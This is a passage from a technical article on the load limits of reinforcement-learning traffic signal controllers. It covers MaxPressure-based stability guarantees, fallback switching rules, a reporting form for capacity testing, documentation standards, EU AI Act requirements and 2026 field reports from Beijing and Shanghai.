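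Each policy ran at the same load it was trained on, so the results support using STOP to train a controller at a demand where ordinary training fails. They don't show that the policy would handle more traffic than it was trained on.

### Learning inside a MaxPressure rule

A stricter approach lets a fixed rule choose the phase and uses learning only to adjust the rule. Zhu and Tan (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, combine two versions of MaxPressure. The queue version uses detectors to count the vehicles on each road and divides the count by the road's length. The travel-time version adds up how long connected vehicles, which transmit their positions, have been on the road, relative to the time they would need if it were empty.

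Every 15 seconds, each version scores all the phases at a junction. The controller rescales the scores so that each version's favourite phase gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0, and then combines them:

combined score = (1 − α) × queue score + α × travel-time score

The learned policy chooses only α, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The phase with the highest combined score gets the green, but no phase can stay red for more than 180 seconds. The table shows an invented example.

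| Phase | Queue score | Travel-time score | Combined, α = 0.25 | Combined, α = 0.5 | Combined, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | **0.75** | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | **0.65** | 0.68 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.75** |

The policy can rank any of these three phases first. But if a phase scores as less urgent than another on both versions, no value of α can put it first, so even a badly trained policy cannot give it the green unless the limit on red time requires it.

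Zhu and Tan prove that the average number of vehicles, including the entry backlog, stays finite for every demand in a certain region. The result holds however the policy chooses α, as long as it doesn't use information from the future. An operator can therefore retrain or replace the policy without needing a new proof. The main assumptions are:

- Average arrival rates are constant, and the controller knows the turning shares, which stay fixed between decisions.
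- Roads inside the network have limited room, and entry queues have unlimited room.
- Each version's measure of congestion has an upper limit on every road and is compatible with a Lyapunov function, like the sum of squares in the basic MaxPressure proof.
- For the travel-time version, vehicles leave a road in the order in which they entered, and repeated greens eventually release some of them even when the road ahead is congested.

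The last assumption rules out permanent gridlock.

The region contains every demand for which some signal policy satisfies a condition of this form:

expected change in the Lyapunov function ≤ K − ε × entry backlog

The condition must hold in every permitted traffic state with the same constants K and ε, and the proof depends heavily on this definition. Roads inside the network hold a limited number of vehicles, so even a bad choice of phase changes the left-hand side by at most a constant. The only part that grows with the backlog is the flow of vehicles into the network, which the model treats as independent of the phase chosen at that moment. The same argument would therefore work for a controller that chose phases at random within the limit on red time.

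The condition is also hard to meet on a crowded network. When an entry road is full, no vehicle can enter it, so a long backlog keeps growing in the short term, whatever the signal does. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what happens once the entry roads fill up, and an operator still needs to measure the controller's capacity.

The main test used a model of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China. It lasted three hours, with demand at 11,000 vehicles an hour, then 15,000 and finally 13,000. The delays include time spent waiting to enter the network.

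| Controller | Average delay | Vehicles finishing per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Queue version | 193.0 s | 12,536 |
| Travel-time version | 178.3 s | 12,558 |
| Best fixed mixture, α = 0.75 | 175.2 s | 12,561 |
| Learned mixture | 162.9 s | 12,575 |

Adjusting α to local conditions cut delay by 7 percent compared with the best fixed value. The number of vehicles on the roads fell again in the final stage under the learned mixture and both of its component rules. The test therefore shows shorter delays at demands that ordinary MaxPressure could probably handle, but it doesn't locate any controller's load limit.

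Zhu and Tan also tested the trained policy, without further training, on a model of 28 junctions in Lianyungang. Its average delay was 167.4 seconds, compared with 163.4 for a policy trained there and 172.2 for the travel-time version. Demand rose in three steps and the run ended at the peak. By then, roughly 2,700 of the 14,300 expected vehicles had not finished their trips even under the best controller, so it is unclear whether the queues would have settled.

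All the comparisons were with versions of MaxPressure. A test against a learned controller that chooses phases freely would show whether the restriction reduces performance, and by how much.

### Why a reward for low pressure is not enough

Many learned controllers use pressure only as an input or in the reward. As Zhu and Tan point out, a policy that chooses the signals directly does not automatically inherit MaxPressure's stability. The basic stability theorem requires the controller to choose the phase with the most pressure at every decision, however long the queues are. A reward only encourages choices that lowered pressure in situations that occurred in training. Suppose a policy copies MaxPressure exactly for queues of up to 60 vehicles but chooses the wrong phase for longer ones. If no training queue exceeded 60, the policy earns the same reward in training as MaxPressure would, but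 a queue can grow without limit once it passes 60.

Low pressure is also a different goal from short queues. Suppose the reward is the negative of the difference between the queues before and after the junction. Five vehicles waiting to enter an empty road score −5, while 40 vehicles waiting behind another 40 score 0. A policy could therefore earn a better reward by filling the road ahead. MaxPressure uses the same difference to choose which vehicles go next, not as a quantity to minimize.

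### Switching on queue length

An operator can also leave the learned controller unrestricted in ordinary traffic and replace it when queues get long. An early version with a proof comes from Liu, Xie and Modiano (2020), in *RL-QN*, who studied general queueing networks. Their method estimates from experience how the queues respond to each decision, and calculates the best policy for queues below a threshold U. Above the threshold, a simple rule that is known to be stable takes over. They prove that, once the method has learned the best policy for the limited range:

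average queue ≤ best possible average + constant × Uᵖ ÷ eᵁ

The power p does not depend on U. The last term shrinks quickly as U rises, because the chance of reaching the threshold falls exponentially while the penalty for each visit above it grows much more slowly. The proof assumes that the simple rule and the best policy for the limited range both bring long queues down on average, that the system can move between any two queue lengths in a reasonable time, and that small estimation errors don't change which policy is best.

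In a test with two queues and one server, the average backlog was 2.38 jobs with a threshold of 5 and 2.24 with a threshold of 10 or 20. With a threshold of 8, it was 23 percent lower than under the simple rule, which always serves the longest queue. Learning helped little in a data switch running at 98 percent of capacity, the load where stability was most at risk. There, the method only matched the simple rule, which was already close to the best possible.

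The calculation also becomes impractical in larger networks. Ten queues with a threshold of 20 have 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, combinations of queue lengths. For their test with ten queues, Liu and colleagues used the known form of the best policy and estimated only the service rates.

Under Wang, Zhang and Ying's 2026 theorem, which the diagnostic guard in the previous section relied on, the learned policy does not need to be nearly perfect.

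This difference affects the choice of threshold. Liu and colleagues' policy keeps queues short by itself, so a higher threshold can help it perform better. A failing policy pushes the queue up to whatever threshold is set, so a higher threshold means a longer queue.

Some signal controllers already switch between rules this way. Al Asif and colleagues describe a version of MaxPressure that counts bicycles and motor vehicles, but ignores the bicycles when the motor-vehicle queue ratio exceeds 0.85. It starts counting them again at the same threshold, so small changes in the ratio around 0.85 can make it switch back and forth between the two rules.

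### A switching rule with two thresholds

Suppose the learned controller at the example junction again behaves like a 60-second cycle, and the heuristic is a 90-second timetable. The switch counts the vehicles left over on both roads at the end of each cycle:

- If more than 60 are left over, the heuristic takes over.
- If fewer than 20 are left over, the learned controller resumes.
- Between 20 and 60, the current controller stays in charge.

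At 800 and 500 vehicles an hour, the learned controller has plenty of spare capacity and the count almost never reaches 60, so drivers still get its shorter delays.

At 1,000 and 625, the queue grows by 42 vehicles an hour under the learned controller and shrinks by 64 an hour under the heuristic. Ignoring random variation, the queue takes 57 minutes to grow from 20 to 60 vehicles and 38 minutes to shrink back to 20. It stays bounded, and the heuristic is in control about 40 percent of the time.

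At 1,200 and 750, the heuristic takes over within about ten minutes. The queue still grows, but more slowly than under the learned controller.

If the switch comes too late, the heuristic can be unable to recover. Any threshold works in the proofs for queueing networks because they assume unlimited room, but a real road fills up. A 600-metre main road, for example, holds about 80 vehicles. Even if all 60 leftover vehicles are on it when the heuristic takes over, the 11 or so that arrive during its red light still fit. With a threshold of 120, the queue could block the junction upstream before the switch. If the blockage cuts the heuristic's maximum flow from 1,689 to 1,600 vehicles an hour, the queue keeps growing by 25 vehicles an hour after the handover. Each road therefore needs its own limit, set below the number of vehicles it can hold.

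Thresholds that are too close together cause a different problem. About 41 vehicles arrive during a 90-second cycle, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the heuristic takes over at 60 and the learned controller resumes at 58, chance alone can switch control back and forth every few minutes. A handover may cut a green short and add a phase change, which costs 5 seconds. One extra phase change in every 90-second cycle would reduce the junction's capacity to:

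1,900 × 75 ÷ 90 = 1,583 vehicles an hour

That is no better than the learned controller's capacity, so the queue would grow by 42 vehicles an hour even with the heuristic in control. It helps to wait for the current green to end before each handover and to keep each controller in control for a minimum time, perhaps 15 minutes. The minimum time should not delay a handover to the heuristic when a road is nearly full.

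The switch also fails if the detectors cannot register the whole queue. Detectors that cover only the last 150 metres of each road count at most 20 vehicles per road, or 40 in total, so the count never reaches 60 and the heuristic never takes over, however long the queue gets. If the detectors cover the whole road but miss half the vehicles, the handover comes at 120 vehicles instead of 60.

A heuristic that uses the same detectors may then perform badly too. Zhu and Tan simulated detectors that missed vehicles on 30 percent of lanes. When the share of missed vehicles on those lanes rose from 10 to 50 percent, average delay rose from 193.5 to 220.5 seconds under the queue version of MaxPressure. Under the learned mixture, which also used connected vehicles, it rose only from 164.2 to 167.7 seconds.

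The switch can allow for this by treating a detector that stays occupied for a whole cycle as a sign that the queue extends beyond it. It must also handle missing data. Zhu and Tan's controller uses whichever of its two versions of MaxPressure still has data, and a preset fallback if neither does. At a single junction, that fallback could be a timetable, which needs no detectors.

The heuristic has to be able to serve the traffic. When Ceton's learned controller failed with a third more traffic, MaxPressure with a 13-second minimum green did much better. Ordinary MaxPressure did worse than the learned controller, so switching to it would probably have made the failure worse.

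Every version of MaxPressure may be inadequate on its own in an oversaturated network. Al Asif and colleagues warn that it can keep sending vehicles into areas that are already congested, because it controls each junction using only the conditions on adjacent roads. Perimeter control addresses this directly by limiting how many vehicles may enter a congested area, but the vehicles it holds back queue elsewhere.

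### Testing the combined controller

The learned controller, the heuristic and the switch together form a new controller with its own capacity and delays. Testing the learned controller and the heuristic separately cannot show how often the switch transfers control, how much green time the handovers lose, or whether the heuristic can clear the queues the learned controller leaves.

The combined controller can also be stable and still cause more delay than the heuristic alone. At 1,000 and 625 vehicles an hour, the switching rule leaves an average of about 40 vehicles waiting at the end of a cycle. The heuristic alone would leave about 13, by a standard approximation. The extra 27 vehicles add about a minute to each driver's delay. If the heuristic has been in control for more than, say, a quarter of the past two hours, keeping it in control until demand falls is therefore better than continuing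 to switch.

On a network, neighbouring junctions may run different controllers at the same time. If a learned policy was trained only alongside other learned policies, a neighbour that switches to a 90-second timetable will send it traffic in larger, less frequent groups than in its training. This could push the policy's junction over its own handover threshold, so an evaluator should check whether handovers spread from one junction to the next.

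The load sweep should include the combined controller as a separate entry, next to the learned controller and the heuristic on their own. Besides the usual queue measurements, the evaluator records the number of handovers and the share of time under each controller. Three further tests cover conditions that a sweep with constant demand would miss:

- Demand rises slowly past the learned controller's limit and then falls at the same rate. With two thresholds, the controller in charge at a given demand can differ between the way up and the way down.
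- The run starts with a queue above the upper threshold and the learned controller in charge, as might happen after a restart.
- The detectors miss vehicles or stop working while the queue is growing.

If the evaluator adjusts the thresholds after any of these tests, the final test needs new traffic.

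## Writing the report of a controller's load limits

A road authority needs to know how much traffic a learned controller can handle and what to run instead when there is more. For the example junction, the summary could be:

"The learned controller cuts average delay by 8 to 20 percent at demands up to 1,430 vehicles an hour. At 1,625, its queues grow by about 42 vehicles an hour, while a 90-second timetable serves all the traffic. We therefore recommend the timetable above 1,430."

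A warning that "performance may degrade under heavy traffic" is true of any traffic signal. An engineer can't tell from it how much traffic counts as heavy, whether drivers will wait ten seconds longer or the queue will grow all morning, or whether another controller would perform better.

### The form

The evidence for such a summary fits into twelve fields.

| Field | What the evaluator enters | Why readers need it |
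|---|---|---|
| Training range | Lowest and highest flow on each movement, turning shares, longest peak | It separates tests of familiar traffic from tests of unfamiliar traffic |
| Demands tested | Vehicles per hour on each approach, length and number of runs | It exposes gaps between the tests |
| Heuristics and their tuning | Each rule, its settings and the demand they suit | A badly tuned rule can create a lead or hide a failure |
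| Advantage at each demand | Relative difference in delay, with a margin of error, where queues are bounded under both controllers | It gives the benefit of the learned controller in ordinary use |
| Crossover load | The neighbouring test demands between which the lead changes hands | Above it, the heuristic is the better choice |
| Capacity limit of each controller | The highest demand with bounded queues and the lowest with growing ones | It shows whether the policy or the junction ran out of capacity |
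| Queue growth, entry backlog and throughput | All three at the first failing demand | The growth rate gives the operator's time to react, and the other two reveal hidden vehicles |
| Worst approach | Queue growth and waiting time there | An average can hide a starved side road |
| Recovery time | Minutes until the queue returns to normal after a stated peak | Congestion can outlast the peak by an hour or more |
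| Probable cause | The suspected fault and the test that points to it | The remedy depends on the fault |
| Fallback and trigger | The replacement controller, the handover rule and the results of testing them together | An untested handover may come too late |
| Not tested | Conditions, heuristics and policies left out | Readers may otherwise assume that the controller passed |

The report should give demand in vehicles per hour, because a traffic authority can compare that with its own counts. An engineer who doesn't know the training demand can't interpret a figure like "125 percent of training demand."

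The report should give the crossover load and the capacity limits as ranges. If the learned controller leads at 1,430 vehicles an hour and trails at 1,495, the crossover lies between those two loads. A single figure such as 1,453 would come from drawing a straight line between the two results, and would look more precise than the tests were.

### An invented example

The example junction can illustrate a completed form. The measurements are invented, but the capacities and growth rates follow from the signal timings. The learned controller again behaves as if it ran a 60-second cycle. The evaluator retimed the fixed plan for each demand, with a maximum cycle of 90 seconds. The evaluator also decided beforehand to count growth of more than 10 vehicles an hour as a failure.

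| Demand (vehicles per hour) | Delay, learned | Delay, retimed plan | Advantage | Queue growth per hour, learned | Queue growth per hour, retimed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 | 19 s | 22 s | 14 ± 3% | none | none |
| 1,300 (training maximum) | 24 s | 30 s | 20 ± 3% | none | none |
| 1,430 | 33 s | 36 s | 8 ± 5% | none | none |
| 1,495 | 47 s | 41 s | −15 ± 9% | none | none |
| 1,560 | 101 s | 46 s | −120 ± 30% | none | none |
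| 1,625 | not compared | not compared | not compared | 42 ± 10 | none |
| 1,690 | not compared | not compared | not compared | 107 ± 10 | 9 ± 6 (undecided) |
| 1,950 | not compared | not compared | not compared | 367 ± 11 | 261 ± 11 |

The form for this junction would then read:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Training range | Main road 400 to 800 vehicles an hour, side road 250 to 500, always in the ratio 8 to 5; peaks of up to one hour |
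| Demands tested | The eight totals above, in the same ratio; ten runs of eight hours at each, with identical arrivals for every controller |
| Heuristics and their tuning | Fixed-time plan with a 63-second cycle, timed for 1,300 vehicles an hour and left unchanged; fixed-time plan retimed for each demand |
| Advantage at each demand | 20 ± 3 percent over the retimed plan at 1,300; 8 ± 5 percent at 1,430; other demands in the table above |
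| Crossover load | Between 1,430 and 1,495 |
| Capacity limit of each controller | Learned controller and unchanged plan: between 1,560 and 1,625. Retimed plan: bounded at 1,625, undecided at 1,690, growing at 1,950 |
| Queue growth, entry backlog and throughput at 1,625 | Learned: 42 ± 10 vehicles an hour, about 180 outside the modelled roads after eight hours, 1,583 served per hour. Retimed plan: no growth, no backlog, 1,625 served |
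| Worst approach | Side road, which gains 30 of the 42 vehicles; after three hours, drivers there wait about 9 minutes longer |
| Recovery time | After an hour at 1,950 and a return to 1,300: 78 minutes under the learned controller, 40 under the retimed plan |
| Probable cause | Too many phase changes. With a 30-second minimum green, the same frozen policy kept its queues bounded at 1,625 |
| Fallback and trigger | 90-second timetable, scheduled for hours that usually exceed 1,430. At other times it takes over when more than 60 vehicles are left at the end of a cycle and hands back below 20. This trigger kept queues bounded at 1,625 |
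| Not tested | Other splits between the roads, sudden surges, faulty detectors, pedestrians, actuated control, MaxPressure, other policies trained in the same way |

The scheduled handover comes well before the learned controller becomes unstable. At 1,560 vehicles an hour its queues are still bounded, but drivers wait more than twice as long as they would under the retimed plan. An authority that switched only at the capacity limit would accept those delays for no benefit. The queue trigger covers busy periods that the schedule doesn't anticipate.

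### Wording the findings

A single verb such as "degrade" could describe almost every row of the results table. More exact wording depends on what the evaluator observed.

| Observation | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Testing stopped at 1,430 | "We did not test the controller above 1,430 vehicles an hour." |
| Testing could not settle the matter | "At 1,690, ten eight-hour runs did not show whether queues were bounded." |
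| The lead shrank but queues stayed bounded | "At 1,430, the advantage fell from 20 to 8 percent. Queues remained stable." |
| Queues grew and a heuristic kept up | "At 1,625, the learned controller failed. The retimed plan served the same traffic." |
| Demand exceeded the junction's capacity | "No signal plan can serve 1,950 vehicles an hour at this junction." |

If testing had stopped at 1,430 vehicles an hour, calling the controller "unsuitable above 1,430 vehicles an hour" would mean reporting a failure that nobody had seen. Calling it "suitable for normal traffic" would also go beyond the evidence if normal traffic sometimes reached 1,500, because the controller would not have been tested at that volume. An authority that expects volumes above 1,430 should ask for a test at those volumes before it decides whether to use the controller.

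A smaller advantage may need no action, since drivers still benefit. Growing queues need a response within a time that the operator can calculate. For example, a queue growing by 42 vehicles an hour gains 60 vehicles in about 86 minutes.

To claim that no signal plan could serve a given demand, an evaluator needs a calculation as well as a test. The claim is correct for the example junction at 1,950 vehicles an hour, because that demand exceeds the junction's saturation flow. At 1,690 vehicles an hour, the retimed plan was at its limit only because the evaluator had capped the cycle at 90 seconds. A 140-second cycle could serve 1,764. The evaluator can therefore write that no tested plan clearly served 1,690, but not that the junction was at capacity.

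Su and colleagues disclose more than most researchers. Their failure analysis covers very light traffic, oversaturation, incidents and junctions with different numbers of phases. But they claim that no signal timing could cope with the heaviest demand, and they report no test against a heuristic to support this. They also call for a monitor that hands control to a safe baseline in unfamiliar traffic, but don't specify what would trigger the handover.

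### When only some trained policies fail

Suppose an evaluator trains five policies the same way and tests each at 1,560 vehicles an hour. Queues stay bounded under four and grow by 60 vehicles an hour under the fifth.

A clear entry would be "one of five trained policies failed at 1,560 vehicles an hour, with queues growing by 60 an hour", followed by the capacity limit of each policy. "The controller sometimes fails at 1,560" would be ambiguous, because it could also mean that a single policy fails on some days.

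Testing five policies gives only a rough idea of how often the training method produces a bad one. If one of the five fails, the standard exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1 to 72 percent. If four of 20 fail, the interval narrows to between 6 and 44 percent. If none of five fail, the true rate could still be as high as 52 percent.

A city that installs one of the four good policies mainly needs the results for that policy. The report should still mention the fifth policy, because the city may retrain the controller in a few years and get a similar one.

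A published average and standard deviation can sometimes rule out a hidden failure in one run. In Su and colleagues' main experiment on the grid of 16 junctions, throughput averaged 4,398 vehicles an hour over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 88. None of five values can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean, so the worst run served at least 4,222 vehicles an hour, and no run collapsed at that demand. Su and colleagues report no spread for the test at 600 vehicles per hour per lane, so a failure in one run could have gone unnoticed.

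### Model cards, reward reports and operating domains

Developers can attach the load-limit form to an existing general template for documenting AI models. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the best-known template, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that users and regulators could compare models in a standard format. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections: the model, its intended use, training data, evaluation data, performance measures, results, factors that may change those results, ethical questions, and caveats with advice for users.

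Nearly everything in the load-limit form would fit under one of these nine headings, but a developer could fill in all of them without testing any demand above the training range, because a general template can't specify a load sweep. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" also notes a concern that the cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. For a signal, those people include the residents of a side road, for whom "9 minutes longer after three hours" is more useful than a change in average delay.

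In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue that even a series of model cards is not enough for a system that affects its own surroundings. Their reward report records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that goal, and what evidence would change their minds. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents reward reports as a complement to model cards and to datasheets, which document training data.

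Several of its fields suit a signal controller. The evaluation section includes the simulator's parameter ranges and the reasons for expecting simulated results to hold on the street. The maintenance section has a review schedule, a change log, and "update triggers", which are events that require a review before the scheduled date. At the example junction, a trigger could be a month in which the busiest hour exceeds 1,430 vehicles on five days.

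Such triggers matter even when the policy never changes. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos in California, where routing apps contributed to congestion by sending drivers along a shortcut. A learned controller that shortens delays could attract traffic in the same way and push demand above the highest volume in its tests. A report from the year of installation would then no longer describe the junction's traffic.

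Makers of automated vehicles use a related idea, the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, such as types of road, speeds and weather. A signal controller's domain would be a range of flows on each approach, with limits on the turning shares and the length of a peak. The form also includes test results, because a designer can declare a domain without testing its edges.

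The equipment must also be able to detect when demand is outside the domain. Once a queue reaches past the detectors, they count only the vehicles that the signal releases, so an overloaded controller can appear to be within its permitted demand. With demand at 1,625 vehicles an hour, detectors at the stop line would register 1,583. The fallback in the example therefore has a queue trigger as well as a schedule.

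### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the technical duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. Among the high-risk uses, Annex III, point 2 lists AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A signal controller falls under this point only if it counts as a safety component and a designated critical entity uses it.

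*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the act in July, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or efficiency don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

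The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk use, and exclude analysis software that doesn't directly trigger changes in traffic management. This suggests that a learned controller is high-risk, though its supplier could argue that it only reduces delay. For a similar controller that can give some road users priority, the guidelines list gridlock and blocked ambulances among the possible results of a malfunction, and a load failure could cause both.

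Under the draft, assessors should also consider backup systems that could prevent the harm. Separate hardware that blocks conflicting greens would reduce the danger of collisions, whatever the policy's output, but it wouldn't prevent gridlock. A controller that sets the lights by itself therefore probably counts as a safety component. This is uncertain because the draft is not binding and dates from May, before the new definition. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

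The critical-entity condition could exclude many junctions. As the European Commission reads it, the classification applies only if a member state has identified the road authority, or the operator of the traffic system, as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. A small town may not be a critical entity, but it can still require the same documents in its purchasing contract, and according to the draft, some buyers are likely to do so.

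For systems on the Annex III list, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the act only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Most road authorities are public, so an existing high-risk controller would generally have until August 2030.

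*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Traffic growth is foreseeable at almost any junction. The statement "Performance may degrade under heavy traffic" would poorly meet the requirement that information be "concise, complete, correct and clear".

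*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to faults and errors. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Neither article prescribes a load sweep or a permitted rate of queue growth, so the provider and the authority have to agree on both.

The July amendments also cover the case where another company becomes the provider, for example by substantially modifying the system. The European Union now explicitly requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The original provider may be fined if it does not. A completed load-limit form would contain much of that information.

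| Load-limit form | Model card | Reward report | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | Training data | Environment details | Article 13: training data, when appropriate |
| Demands, heuristics and advantage | Evaluation data, quantitative analyses | Evaluation environment, offline evaluations | Article 13: tested accuracy and robustness |
| Crossover load and capacity limits | Intended use | Performance standards | Article 13: circumstances that affect robustness |
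| Probable cause | Caveats and recommendations | Limitations | Article 25: known failure modes |
| Fallback and trigger | Caveats and recommendations | System maintenance | Article 15: backup and fail-safe plans |
| Not tested | Caveats and recommendations | Evaluation validity | No direct equivalent |

A provider can most easily leave the last row out of a legal document, because the act refers to known and foreseeable circumstances and the provider may know nothing about conditions it never tested. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), which combined model cards with EU rules before the act was final, includes a description of the model's capabilities and limitations. An authority can ask for the untested conditions as part of the limitations.

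### Two field reports from 2026

Reports from Beijing and Shanghai describe AI systems that control signals on real streets. Both give encouraging figures but omit most of the information needed to fill in the form.

| Field | Chaoyang Road, Beijing | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Training range | Not given | Not given |
| Demand | Off-peak, no volumes | No volumes; flow up 14.9 percent in one area |
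| Comparison | The same road before the change | Earlier speeds, with no description of the earlier signal plans |
| Result | Stops on a return trip down from 18 or 19 to 7 or 8 | Average speed up 4.1 to 14.3 percent, depending on the group of roads |
| Queues and capacity limit | Not given | One resident's account |
| Worst approach and recovery time | Not given | Not given |
| Fallback | A call for a manual takeover plan | Not given |

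The Beijing figures come from a Beijing News commentary, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026). Chaoyang Road has 29 sets of signals, so a return trip passes 58. Outside peak hours, drivers used to stop at about 32 percent of them and now stop at about 13 percent. The commentary calls this a reduction of almost half, but it is about 60 percent.

A reduction in stops off-peak gives almost no information about how a controller performs at the peak. Fewer stops in light traffic suggest that drivers meet a well-timed series of green lights, but the same timing can fail in heavy traffic because vehicles that arrive on green run into the queue left from the previous cycle. The number of stops also leaves out how long each stop lasts and how long drivers wait on the side roads.

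Beijing News describes the system as a signal-control agent that collects traffic data from radar and other sensors and adjusts its strategy to the volume at different times of day. That description would also fit a conventional adaptive system, and the commentary does not name a training method. It calls for a plan to return to traditional control after equipment faults, extreme weather or a network failure. It does not list heavy demand, which can cause a load failure even when all the equipment is working.

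Shanghai's results, reported in Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), are more relevant to busy roads. Average speed rose by 4.1 percent across more than 1,200 junctions, 14.3 percent on 15 key road sections and 12 percent in five core areas. The citywide gain is modest, saving about 6 seconds per kilometre at 25 kilometres an hour. Xinhua presents the system as a remedy for rush-hour congestion but doesn't give the hours or traffic volumes the averages cover.

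The best evidence about heavy traffic comes from 20 junctions around Changhai Hospital, where flow rose by 14.9 percent and average speed by 13.2 percent. More traffic normally slows drivers, so a rise in both suggests queues became shorter. A local resident told Xinhua that getting past the hospital in the morning now usually takes one green light instead of two or three, which would mean fewer cycle failures.

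However, flow measures only the traffic that gets through, so demand may have been higher. In another part of the city, the system releases vehicles from an upstream junction in batches so that they don't overwhelm the next one. If it does the same around the hospital, some of the queue may have moved outside the measured area. That would raise the average speed inside the area even if total delay did not fall. The original queue formed because the hospital's car park was full, and Xinhua doesn't report whether parking also changed.

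It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the signals, because the current agent also recommends changes to lanes. According to Xinhua, an earlier version, based on a large AI model, produced only automatic signal plans. A large model is a trained neural network, but Xinhua doesn't mention reinforcement learning or explain whether the model chooses each phase or sets the timings of an ordinary controller. Neither city's system can be confirmed as a learned controller in the sense used here.

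Peak-hour stops and side-road queues on Chaoyang Road would show whether the improvement holds in heavy traffic. In Shanghai, the most useful addition would be queue lengths at the edge of the hospital area before and after the change. Running a newly retimed conventional plan on alternate weeks in either city would show how much of the gain depends on AI.
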